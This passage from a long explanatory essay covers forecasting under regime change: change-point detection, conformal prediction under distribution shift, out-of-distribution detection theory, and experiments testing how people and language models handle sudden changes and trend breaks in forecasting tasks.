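A Bayesian can use this method to allow for a swapped coin. It both detects the change and adjusts the forecasts. When Adams and MacKay ran it on measurements from drilling a well, the forecasts became more spread out right after each change, because the new run contained so little data.

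To use the method, someone must still specify the hazard rate, the range of possible new conditions and which features of the data can change. Adams and MacKay applied it to daily returns on the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, a period that included the Watergate affair and an oil embargo. Their model fixed the average return at zero and let only the volatility change, so it could not represent the start of a steady market decline.

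### Before any outcomes arrive

CUSUM and the run-length method both detect a change from the outcomes that follow it, so neither can detect the 8:15 bus's new route on the first morning, before there are any outcomes. This problem is worse for long-range forecasts, as Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) explain in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*. The outcome of a six-month forecast is known only six months after the forecast is made, and by then it may reflect a regime that has already ended.

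They therefore look for changes in the forecast's inputs. This can reveal covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes but similar cases still turn out as they used to, as in a winter with more snowy mornings. It can't reliably reveal concept shift, where the inputs look the same but lead to different outcomes, as when a new timetable makes trains late in any weather.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that if nothing restricts how outcomes depend on inputs in the new situation, no procedure that uses only old outcomes and new inputs can guarantee calibration there. For some pair of situations that look identical beforehand, every procedure has a calibration error of at least 25 percentage points in one of the two. Suppose the trains on a new railway line will be late either 25% or 75% of the time. Until the first trains run, any forecast is at least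 25 points off in one of these cases.

A notice about the bus route solves part of the problem because it changes the input on the first morning. From the notice, a language model could infer, before any bus has run, that last year's records no longer apply. But the notice doesn't give the new frequency, so the model would have no better number to replace its old one.

### Answering only above a threshold

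A system that can't trust its confidence estimate might abstain. In selective prediction, Chow's rule gives the best confidence threshold for doing so. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of $c$, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the system should abstain when $p$ is below $1-c$.

The table shows a hypothetical model answering 1,000 questions. The last two columns show how its error changes with its answer rate as the threshold drops from 95% to 60%.

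| Stated confidence | Questions | Wrong answers | Answer rate at this threshold | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 40% | 5% |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | 70% | 11% |
| 60% | 300 | 120 | 100% | 20% |

With a loss of 0.3 per abstention, Chow's threshold is 70%, so the model answers the first two groups. Errors add 80 to the loss and abstentions add 90, for a total of 170. The loss would be 200 if the model answered everything, or if it answered only the first group.

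Chow's rule requires $p$ to be the real probability of being right, which is why the new questions have to resemble the old ones. Suppose the model is just as confident about a new subject, but 30% of its 95% answers are wrong. At the 95% threshold it still answers 40% of the questions, so the answer rate doesn't reveal that the error rate has risen from 5% to 30%. Afrin and Shihab add that a model may still rank its answers correctly when its probabilities have become useless. The curve would then slope the right way, but the old threshold would no longer deliver the error rate its user chose. A shift that makes the model less confident is safer because the model abstains more, but only experiments can show how often shifts have this effect on real models.

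### Ranges built from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to put a range around the next forecast. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version called split conformal prediction. For the train, it would take 99 mornings not used to build the forecaster and sort them by how many minutes the forecast arrival time was off. If the 90th smallest error is 6 minutes, tomorrow's range is the forecast plus or minus 6 minutes.

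The guarantee holds if tomorrow is exchangeable with the 99 past mornings, meaning that shuffling the 100 mornings would not change the probability of the data. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the arrival time.

The ranges can have 90% coverage even if the forecaster is bad, though they will be wider. This requires tomorrow to be like the calibration mornings, so that its error is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. If a new timetable makes big errors more common, coverage falls below 90% while the range stays at 6 minutes either side.

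Conformal prediction gives a sensible warning when a reference class is too small. With eight or fewer past errors, no finite range can have a 90% guarantee, so the formula gives an infinite range. It gives no such warning when there are many past errors but all are out of date.

### What can be recovered after a shift

If the mix of cases has changed but nothing else has, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Suppose 10 of 100 past mornings were snowy, but half of next month's will be. Each snowy morning should count nine times as much as a dry one when choosing the error that sets the range. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% ranges contained 90.2% of outcomes when the mix stayed the same and 82.2% after the researchers changed it. Reweighting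 brought this back to 90.8%, but the researchers knew the correct weights, which people usually have to estimate.

Reweighting works only if snow affects the trains as it did before and the old record contains some snowy mornings, since weights can't make up for missing cases. Even then, by a standard rule of thumb, the 100 mornings are equivalent to only 36 equally weighted ones, so interval coverage varies more from one sample to another.

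When the shift is of an unknown kind, Barber and colleagues bound how much interval coverage can be lost:

$$\text{lost interval coverage} \le \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on past case $i$, between 0 and 1, and $d_i$ measures how much the distribution of the data would change if that case and the new one swapped places. (It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.)

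Suppose the timetable changed 20 mornings ago, after 180 mornings under the old one, and $d_i$ is 0.28 for the old mornings and zero for the new ones. If all 200 mornings count equally, interval coverage could fall by up to 25 percentage points. If each morning counts 5% less than the one after it, the bound falls to about 9.5 points. But if each counts 10% less, the total weight is too small for a finite 90% range.

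Users have to choose the weights without looking at the data, and they can't observe the distances, so relying on the bound means assuming that the heavily weighted cases resemble the new one. That assumption fails on the first morning under a new timetable, however strongly the weights favour recent days, because all the earlier days ran on the old timetable.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid assumptions about the data by correcting the ranges after each outcome:

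$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

The target miss rate is $\alpha$, the working miss rate that sets the next range is $\alpha_t$, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and a step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.05 points.

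They prove that the average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes, but with these settings the theorem guarantees only that the rate is within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 observations. Guaranteeing that it is within one point takes about 18,000. The proof also relies on the range becoming infinite, and so unable to miss, when the working rate drops below zero. A forecaster who gave an infinite range nine days out of ten and an empty range on the tenth would meet the same long-run target.

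The method did much better than the theorem requires when Gibbs and Candès used it to forecast stock market volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal ranges failed badly for shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ranges still contained the true value close to 90% of the time. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, which can hide poor coverage in the first few weeks of a crisis.

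Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that enforcing the long-run average too strictly makes the chance of a miss fluctuate from one forecast to the next, even when the world is perfectly stable. If every range has exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome, the number of misses in 10,000 forecasts will still typically differ from 1,000 by about 30. A method that keeps the count much closer to 1,000 has to make some ranges too wide or too narrow to compensate for earlier luck. Looser control need not have this effect.

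Several methods from 2026 estimate which past periods belong to the current regime. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, weights each past error by how recent it is, how typical its conditions are of recent conditions, how close they are to today's, and how likely it is that both periods belong to the same regime. A correction like that of Gibbs and Candès then adjusts for remaining errors. Across 48 economic and financial series, the lowest interval coverage was 80.7%, against a target of 90%. A competing method gave narrower intervals, but its coverage fell to 75% on its worst series.

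Oancea found that the weights accounted for only a small part of this reliability. The weights also cannot identify a new regime, because the method divides all of each period's probability among a fixed number of regimes estimated from past data. At least until someone re-estimates those regimes, it must treat an unprecedented period as some mixture of them. *SPACE* (2026), which forecasts several quantities at once, instead tests whether blocks of past data belong to the current regime. Its guarantee assumes that the test catches blocks crossing a regime boundary with high probability, so it largely assumes that changes can be detected.

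### Learning to recognize novelty

Machine-learning researchers call the general task out-of-distribution detection. A system trains only on familiar cases and then has to judge whether each later case is familiar or novel. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a system can learn to do this. Learning here means that, with enough familiar examples, the system's performance approaches the best that its family of detectors could achieve, for every combination of familiar and novel cases under consideration.

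They prove that if nothing restricts those combinations, learning is impossible for any family that can separate ordinary cases from unfamiliar ones in more than one way. The problem is that the two kinds of cases can overlap. In the timetable data, tomorrow's 8:15 on the new route looks like every other 8:15. Whether to flag it depends on how common rerouted buses are, and records of ordinary buses contain no information about that, no matter how many there are.

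Learning can fail even if familiar and novel cases never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that it does when three conditions hold:

- For every possible case, at least one detector in the family would flag it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that it can sort in every possible way.
- There is no limit on how many different cases its detectors can accept as familiar.

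Common neural networks meet these conditions when their inputs can vary continuously. Any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, and a gap could contain either novel cases or unseen cases of the familiar kind.

They also show that learning can succeed if there are finitely many possible inputs and the family includes nearly every possible detector. It can also succeed if the familiar cases can follow only finitely many distributions and, for each distribution, a single detector does nearly as well as possible on the familiar cases and on every kind of novel case that might accompany them.

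Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by allowing the number of examples needed to vary with the distribution. A system can then learn to detect novel cases if they always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, or if the two kinds don't overlap and either has a sufficiently smooth distribution. A lack of overlap alone is still not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard benchmarks because the benchmarks have properties like these.

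By this standard, the question about a town on Mars should be easier to flag than the rerouted bus, provided the system represents it as far from familiar questions. The learners in these theorems train only on familiar cases, whereas a language model has read about many rerouted buses, market crashes and failed forecasts, and may have learned what a broken reference class tends to look like. The theorems don't rule this out, but the next break may not resemble the ones the model has read about.

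### Can the warning itself be calibrated?

Suppose a model learns to issue the warning "no reference class applies". Checking the warning's calibration would require a class of comparable cases, which doesn't exist if the warning is correct. Researchers can instead check the warnings as a group. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 90% ranges for 1,000 quantities and attaches the warning to 200 of them before anyone knows the outcomes.

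| | Forecasts | Outcomes outside the range | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Flagged | 200 | 70 | 35% |

This is a fair test by Dawid's standard, because the model attached its warnings in advance. The ranges without a warning are as reliable as promised, and those with one fail far more often. If the outcomes are independent, the 25-point gap is about seven times its standard error, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. The evidence is much weaker if a single financial crisis caused most of the 70 misses. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) works out how much interval coverage varies by chance when outcomes depend on earlier ones, which is the calculation a checker would need here.

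A higher miss rate could just mean that the model attaches the warning to hard questions. A checker could test whether the model identifies deep uncertainty by splitting the flagged forecasts into successive batches of 40. Here are two invented models, each with 70 misses in total.

| Batch | Misses, model A | Misses, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 26 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 |
| 4 | 15 | 28 |
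| 5 | 14 | 5 |

Model A's flagged ranges miss about 35% of the time in every batch. Its warning is useful but literally false, because the flagged forecasts turned out to be a good reference class. Someone could use past errors to widen those ranges until 90% of them held. Model B's warning is much closer to true, because its miss rate varies between 5% and 70% across batches, far more than chance would explain, and no single correction would have worked for every batch.

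In practice, warning signs can be much weaker than these. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. A correction to these probabilities that was fitted on one subject can fail on a new one, and they tested whether the difference in accuracy between the two subjects predicts this failure. The correlation was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers. They also built a test that certifies failure with a statistical guarantee, but it had only a 13% chance of detecting a failure even with 1,024 labelled answers. Fitting a new correction to just 16 labelled answers from the new subject was more useful, doing harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a standard correction carried over from the old subject.

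Nobody can collect 16 outcomes for the first town on Mars. If model B attaches its warning to a question about that town, its record is a reason to distrust any number it gives with the warning. The record doesn't provide a better number or the probability that the warning is right in this case. The 35% miss rate would apply only if the Mars question resembled the flagged questions in the table. Those questions all had outcomes that someone could check, so probably many more of them were about situations like a rerouted bus than about a new planet.

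A checker could look only at flagged questions about events with no precedent. If there were 40 of these with 30 misses, and the other 160 had 40 misses, the miss rates would be 75% and 25%, and the original 35% would describe neither group. But the 40 have little in common except that each was unlike anything before it, so Alfred's problem at the rodeo applies to these warnings as it did to the spectators.

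## Experiments in which the data change inside the prompt

An experimenter who generates the data knows exactly when the process changes and can calculate the best available forecast at every step. This gives a standard for judging how well people and models handle the change. Psychologists were already running such experiments on people in the 1960s.

### What people do when the urn may have changed

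In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) drew balls from two urns, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. Each round started with the red urn, and before every draw there was a fixed chance of switching permanently to the blue one. Participants knew this chance and the contents of both urns. After each ball, they stated the probability that the switch had happened.

Suppose the first two balls are blue. In a stable system with noisy signals, the urns are 40% and 60% blue, and the chance of a switch between them before each draw is 5%. In an unstable system with precise signals, the urns are 10% and 90% blue, and the chance of a switch is 20%.

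| What happened | Stable and noisy | Unstable and precise |
|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first ball | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1620 |
| Switch before the second ball | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0114 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0144 |
| No switch | 0.95² × 0.4² = 0.1444 | 0.8² × 0.1² = 0.0064 |
| Probability of a switch | 17% | 96% |

The last row is the sum of the first two rows divided by the sum of all three. The same two blue balls are weak evidence in one system and nearly conclusive in the other.

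People responded mainly to the colour of each ball and too little to the system that produced it, which Massey and Wu call system neglect. In the most unstable and precise of the twelve systems in the first experiment, a blue ball should typically have raised people's estimates by 23 percentage points, but raised them by only 12.

In another experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball. In the most stable and noisy system, they first predicted blue far too early, when the chance that the urn had changed was 11% on average. In the most unstable and precise system, they waited until it was 90%, which was too late. Even an ideal forecaster would first predict blue at about 75% in that system, because one blue ball moves the probability so far.

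Practice helps only a little. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave 240 people twenty rounds each in a single system, with feedback after every round, and the pattern weakened only modestly. (They also use the example of two blue balls, but give 92% for the unstable system, which is the answer for a 10% chance of a switch.)

Language models may share people's tendency to overreact in stable conditions and underreact in unstable ones. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave GPT-4 and other models of its generation nine experiments first run on people, including a forecasting task designed to test for this bias. Across the nine experiments, the models largely reproduced the effects found in people, though the spread of their answers often differed.

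Massey and Wu's participants faced risk, in Knight's sense, because they knew every relevant probability, including the chance of a change and the contents of the second urn. When a real bus route changes, riders have not been told how likely a change was or how likely a bus is to come after it.

### How a transformer can average over change points

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, examined whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can do this kind of calculation. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 30 pairs, each with an input $x$ and a result $y$. One linear rule linked $x$ to $y$ up to the change point, and a second rule, drawn independently, applied afterward:

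$$y_i = \begin{cases}\langle w_1, x_i\rangle + \text{noise}, & i \le n^* \\ \langle w_2, x_i\rangle + \text{noise}, & i > n^*.\end{cases}$$

The model had to predict each result from its input and the earlier pairs. If it doesn't know the change point $n^*$, the best forecast is a weighted average:

$$\hat y_t = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\, m_k(t).$$

Here $m_k(t)$ is the forecast that uses only the data since a possible change point $k$, and $\alpha_k(t)$ is the probability that the change happened at $k$. This is closely related to Adams and MacKay's run-length method.

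Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can approximate this average as closely as desired. Their construction works as follows:

1. Keep running totals of the products of inputs and results up to each position.
2. For each possible change point, subtract the total at that point from the current total, which leaves the total for the data since then.
3. Use what is left to calculate a forecast, and the probability of that change point.
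4. Average the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities.

For example, if a train has accumulated 20 minutes of delay over ten mornings and 70 minutes over fifteen, subtracting the totals gives an average of 10 minutes a morning since the tenth. In the construction, each possible change point needs its own attention head, a component that retrieves information from earlier positions. A transformer given the exact change point needs only one. The proof shows that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them.

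To see what training does find, they gave the models four levels of information about the change.

| What the model knows | First forecast after the change | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The exact point, in advance | About as bad as having no data | Improve as data on the new rule arrive |
| The exact point, one step late | Almost ten times worse than that | Match the fully informed model from the next step |
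| The range in which it lies | Almost ten times worse than that | Need several more observations to recover |
| Nothing | Almost ten times worse than that | Need several more observations to recover |

On average over 5,000 test sequences, the fully informed model came close to the best possible forecaster given the change point. The model given only the range closely tracked the ideal weighted average. A second task, in which each state of a system depended on the previous one, gave similar results.

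The first row corresponds to a forecaster who reads the notice about the 8:15 bus and so avoids a very bad forecast, but doesn't yet have a good one. In one variant, the second rule was roughly the first with its signs reversed. The fully informed model learned to use the old data with the signs reversed instead of discarding them, which it could do because it had been trained on sequences with that relationship.

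Practice also explains the last row. In training, the change always came between the 10th and the 20th pair. In the test it came after the 12th, which Dudley and colleagues chose so that a model couldn't succeed just by expecting a change in the middle of the range. But a model that was told nothing could still learn the range from its training, and they say this made it equivalent to the model that was told. Both models began to hedge before the change, which made their early forecasts worse.

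Every training sequence also had exactly one change, from one linear rule to another. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can learn to detect a familiar kind of change from its effects and correct its forecasts. It doesn't test how the model would handle a curved rule, a second change, or a sequence in which nothing changes. These transformers output only numbers, so they could not have stated in words that the rule had changed.

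Dudley and colleagues also tested TabPFN, a model pretrained for tabular data, on real series with known dates of possible change. One test used records of infectious disease in Thailand from 1980 to 2021 and looked at the periods around changes in government policy. Adding each observation's position relative to the policy change reduced the error of forecasts made shortly before the change by about 25%. Every version of the model also received a label indicating whether the policy should raise or lower cases.

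The other test also gave TabPFN the number of business days to the nearest interest-rate announcement by the US Federal Reserve. This lowered the average error in its forecasts of the federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index. The abstract calls this volatility forecasting, but the model predicted the next day's value. In both tests the researchers supplied the dates, so the results show that TabPFN can use information about a change, but not whether it could have detected one itself.

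### A language model reads a jump in the numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on an ordinary language model, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They gave the model a comma-separated list of whole numbers, each between 0 and 999. The model represents each of these numbers as a single token, so its next-token probabilities give a complete forecast of the next number.

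The first 1,000 numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean then jumped to 700. The mean of the model's forecast soon followed, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct value. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because the model needs about 100 numbers to learn a distribution even when the prompt contains no earlier data.

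Sarfati and colleagues interpret the wide spread as uncertainty about what the new data represent. In an appendix, they compare the model with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. The table shows approximately how this observer would respond, alongside an invented observer who gives each number 5% less weight than the number after it.

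| New numbers read | Ideal observer: mean | Spread | Forgetful observer: mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 10 | 304 | 108 | 461 | 220 |
| 50 | 319 | 131 | 669 | 146 |
| 100 | 336 | 152 | 698 | 105 |
| 300 | 392 | 196 | 700 | 100 |

Llama's mean moved much faster than the ideal observer's, so Llama was not treating the whole list as one fixed process. But that observer is ideal only if the distribution never changes. An observer that allowed for changes would react almost at once, because a number from the new distribution supplies about 8 nats of evidence on average, more than the 6.91 nats CUSUM would require to keep false alarms at least 1,000 observations apart.

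The wide spread is also weaker evidence of uncertainty about the process than it looks. Both observers in the table widen their forecasts after the jump only because they mix old numbers with new ones. The forgetful observer has no way to represent a change, yet its mean adjusts quickly and its spread widens and then recovers, just as Llama's do.

### Forgetting instead of detecting

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found that steady forgetting describes several small models well. They showed versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma 100 rolls of a loaded die whose favoured face changed after the 50th roll, or 100 numbers whose mean dropped from 2 to −2 at the same point. They then looked for the rate of forgetting that best matched each model's forecasts. Before each new observation, their formula raises the previous belief to a power $\gamma$:

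$$p'_{t-1}(\theta) \propto \left[p_{t-1}(\theta \mid D_{1:t-1})\right]^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, old evidence keeps its full weight, and with a smaller value it counts for less at every step. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and it was lower for models trained to follow instructions.

A model that forgets old observations at a steady rate will recover from any change without having to detect it. However, it also discards good data when nothing changes. If it forgets 5% per observation, its evidence never exceeds the equivalent of 20 observations, however long the record. It also doesn't help a user who wants to know whether last year's bus records still apply, because it discounts them equally whether or not the route has changed.

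The same study found some evidence that a model does more than forget earlier data. An algorithm sorted one model's internal states into two groups without being told when the data changed, and the groups matched the states before and after the change almost perfectly. This meets a minimal definition of detection, but the states might only reflect the model's current estimate, not the fact that the data have changed.

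Another of Sarfati and colleagues' experiments provides better evidence. The numbers alternated between the two distributions in ten blocks of 1,000, and Llama adjusted faster after later switches than after early ones. A fixed rate of forgetting can't explain this, because after 1,000 numbers almost no trace of the previous switch would remain. The model may have learned that this list tends to change suddenly, or it may have learned to return to a distribution that had already appeared. Switching to a third distribution would help to separate these explanations.

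None of this shows that Llama can recognize a process unlike any it has learned. Its forecasts became bell-shaped, like a normal distribution, after about 100 numbers, which Sarfati and colleagues point out are too few to reveal that shape. They conclude that the model is biased toward normal distributions, and both halves of the data in their main test were normally distributed. They also read the forecasts directly from the model's token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would tell a user about the jump.

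### When a rule changes

Other experiments change a rule that the model has to work out. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match is right. After enough correct matches, the rule changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models typically adapted to feedback faster than people. But every model except DeepSeek made more errors by sticking to the old rule than by answering at random, whereas people's errors were more often random.

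This doesn't necessarily mean that models are stubborn. Nothing reveals the new rule until a match fails, so even a perfect player must make some errors of the first kind. If a player makes few careless errors, nearly all of its errors will be of the first kind.

*AdaExploreBench* (2026) gives models a harder task. They act as agents and have to discover which factors affect outcomes in a changing environment. Sometimes a new factor replaces an old one, and sometimes a factor stays relevant but its effect reverses. In 17.7% of episodes, the agents identified both replacements but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1%. A reversal is harder to get right, since the agent must work out the direction of the effect both before and after the change. Missing one is still worrying, because a forecaster who keeps using the old relationship will adjust predictions in the wrong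 direction.

### Finding regime changes in documents

Language models can also read announcements, which may reveal a change before any outcomes do. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the US government bond market from 2010 to 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, two consecutive meetings at a time, and classified each transition as a major pivot, an incremental step or no change.

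The researchers then used a statistical test to check whether 14 market and economic series behaved differently before and after each proposed pivot. They also worked in reverse, using standard change detectors to find candidate dates in the same series and asking Claude to judge whether the minutes around each date could plausibly explain a break. They compared the results with a list of 26 events. Recall is the share of those events that a method found, and precision is the share of its detections that matched an event.

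| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's proposals from the minutes | 77% | 87% |
| Binary segmentation, the best detector using only data | 65% | 71% |
| PCMCI, the weakest detector using only data | 35% | 69% |
| Claude's proposals combined with PCMCI | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proposals from the minutes | 85% | 81% |

The combination found some events that the minutes alone did not reveal, such as the interest-rate rise around the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The statistical test approved every date that either model proposed, so it contributed less than its role in the method suggests.

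These scores are also easier to achieve than they look. A detection could match an event up to 90 days away, so a date chosen at random from the fifteen years would have a roughly 60% chance of falling close enough to one of the 26 events. Claude placed most of its matches on the exact day, but it could choose only from the dates of committee meetings, and most of the listed events happened at meetings. The Federal Reserve publishes its minutes three weeks after each meeting, so nobody could have used this method on the day of the meeting.

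A bigger problem is that the models may have learned the answers in training. The listed events, such as the emergency rate cut of March 2020, are among the most widely discussed in recent economic history. Yi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for the first version of the list, then checked each event against official records. They used a different model as the detector so that no model would be evaluating its own answers. But if GPT-5.5 could produce these dates from memory, Claude and DeepSeek could probably produce many of them too.

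The study does not control for the possibility that Claude recalled the dates from its training. The researchers could have asked Claude for the dates without showing it the minutes, removed names and dates from the text, or used meetings held after its training ended. Good results on the later meetings would be the strongest evidence that Claude detected the change from the documents.

Claude also had a lot of help recognizing a regime change. The instructions included a definition of a major pivot, guidance to expect no more than one a year, and examples such as the first rate rise and the adoption of a new policy framework, which are the kinds of events on the list. A user who asks for next month's bond yield gives no such instructions, so the model would have to recognize without help that the minutes make older data less relevant.

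## Forecasting tests in which a trend breaks

Unlike Claude in the Federal Reserve study, a model given only some past figures has to assess whether the trend will last. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested 29 language models on such tasks. The more capable models tended to score worse on long-range forecasts of quantities that had been growing fast.

### A strategy game with a hidden future

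*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) bases part of its test on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations compete for land, money and technology. Computer players start a game, and the researchers pause it at turn 60. A language model reads a report of about 300 lines, which includes the size of each civilization's treasury every five turns, and forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The researchers resume the game to get the answers. No model can have seen the outcomes in training, and the researchers can generate as many wars and collapses as they need.

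The model gives five percentiles for each quantity. A 10th percentile of 200 gold, for example, means a 10% chance that the treasury will hold less than that. The researchers score the whole forecast with the CRPS.

Merrill and colleagues compared these scores with each model's rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if the more capable of any two models always forecasts better, −1 if it always forecasts worse, and around 0 if capability makes no difference. For forecasts 30 turns ahead, the correlation across 28 models was +0.67. For forecasts 210 turns ahead it was −0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

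The reversal came from quantities that can collapse. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48% of them. At the longest range, the correlation was negative for all four. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for a civilization's overall score, which can't decline for long under the rules. Only the result for treasuries was statistically significant on its own. Without treasuries, the correlation shrank to −0.26, which could be chance.

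Nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely could read the reports well, answering questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly. They were much worse at judging how little turn 60 reveals about turn 270. On yes-or-no questions that far ahead, their average Brier score was 0.264, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Merrill and colleagues traced the reversal to the 90th percentile. More capable models set it higher and were penalized heavily when growth stopped. The 10th percentile is a better indicator of whether a model anticipates a collapse, because a forecaster who knows that treasuries often crash will set it low. Lee and colleagues report that at the two longest ranges, about half of all treasuries ended up below the 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. More capable models did no better on this measure, since the correlation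 between a model's capability and the share of outcomes below its 10th percentile was 0.01 across the four quantities that can collapse.

The game also lets researchers announce a change, like the notice about the 8:15 bus. Lee and colleagues copied saved games, switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the altered games run. All nine models forecast better on average when they were told about the change. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, however, news of the republic made the forecasts worse. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.169 with no announcement, 0.165 with a meaningless one and 0.360 with the news.

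### Epidemics and straight lines

Freeciv is complicated, so Merrill and colleagues also generated 50 simpler series from a standard epidemic model, in which infected people pass on the disease until they recover. The language models saw the first 60 days, when cases were still rising, as a list of unlabelled numbers. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The language models forecast up to 210 days ahead, and more capable models tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality.

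The researchers repeated the test with series that grow in a straight line and then drop, and the correlation became +0.61. When the series never recovered from the drop, the correlation was +0.70. They conclude that the problem occurs only when a series has both accelerating growth and a break.

The straight-line result doesn't show that capable models foresaw the drop. A straight line doesn't climb very far in 210 days, so a forecaster who ignores the possibility of a drop makes only a modest error. Merrill and colleagues also didn't test a case in which accelerating growth continues, and an epidemic could hardly provide one. If 200 new cases a day grew by 15% daily, there would be about 58 million a day after another 90 days, but the largest simulated population is one million. These epidemics would run out of people to infect even without an intervention. A forecaster could therefore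 predict that the growth would end without foreseeing any change in policy, but would first have to guess that the numbers came from an epidemic.

More capable models also differ from weaker ones in age, maker and training. To isolate two contributors to capability, size and further training to follow instructions, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion or 405 billion parameters, each before and after that training. Each version continued the same 100 epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times, and the ten continuations of a series served as the version's forecast for it. Here are the median CRPS values at 210 days (lower is better).

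| Version of Llama 3.1 | Epidemics | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before further training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405 billion, before | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | 5.4 |

Larger model size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the combination was much worse than either alone. Further training multiplied the error by at least ten in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. These effects did not appear in forecasts 16 days ahead. The average errors are far higher than the medians, reaching about $4 \times 10^{54}$ for the last version, because some continuations reached absurdly large values. The further training combines several methods, so the comparison can't show which one is responsible.

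Merrill and colleagues then turned to real data, again without labels.

| Data | Forecast range | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928 to 1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| The same measles data | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
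| US influenza, modern seasons | All ranges pooled | +0.14 |

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because a break had occurred. For measles, they used all 1,339 combinations of state and season with good enough records, so the sample includes both mild and severe outbreaks. Influenza spreads less explosively, so they expected not to see the reversal there if fast growth was the cause. The influenza correlation could easily be due to chance, as could a similar one (+0.22) for historical epidemics, which was based on forecasts from only seven models.

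### Sensible hedges and runaway forecasts

A high 90th percentile isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose that in twenty measles seasons, sixteen peak at 100 cases a week and four at 1,000, and nobody can tell in advance which kind is coming. Here is how pinball loss would score the 90th percentiles of three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | 90th percentile | Outcomes at or below it | Average loss |
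|---|---|---|---|
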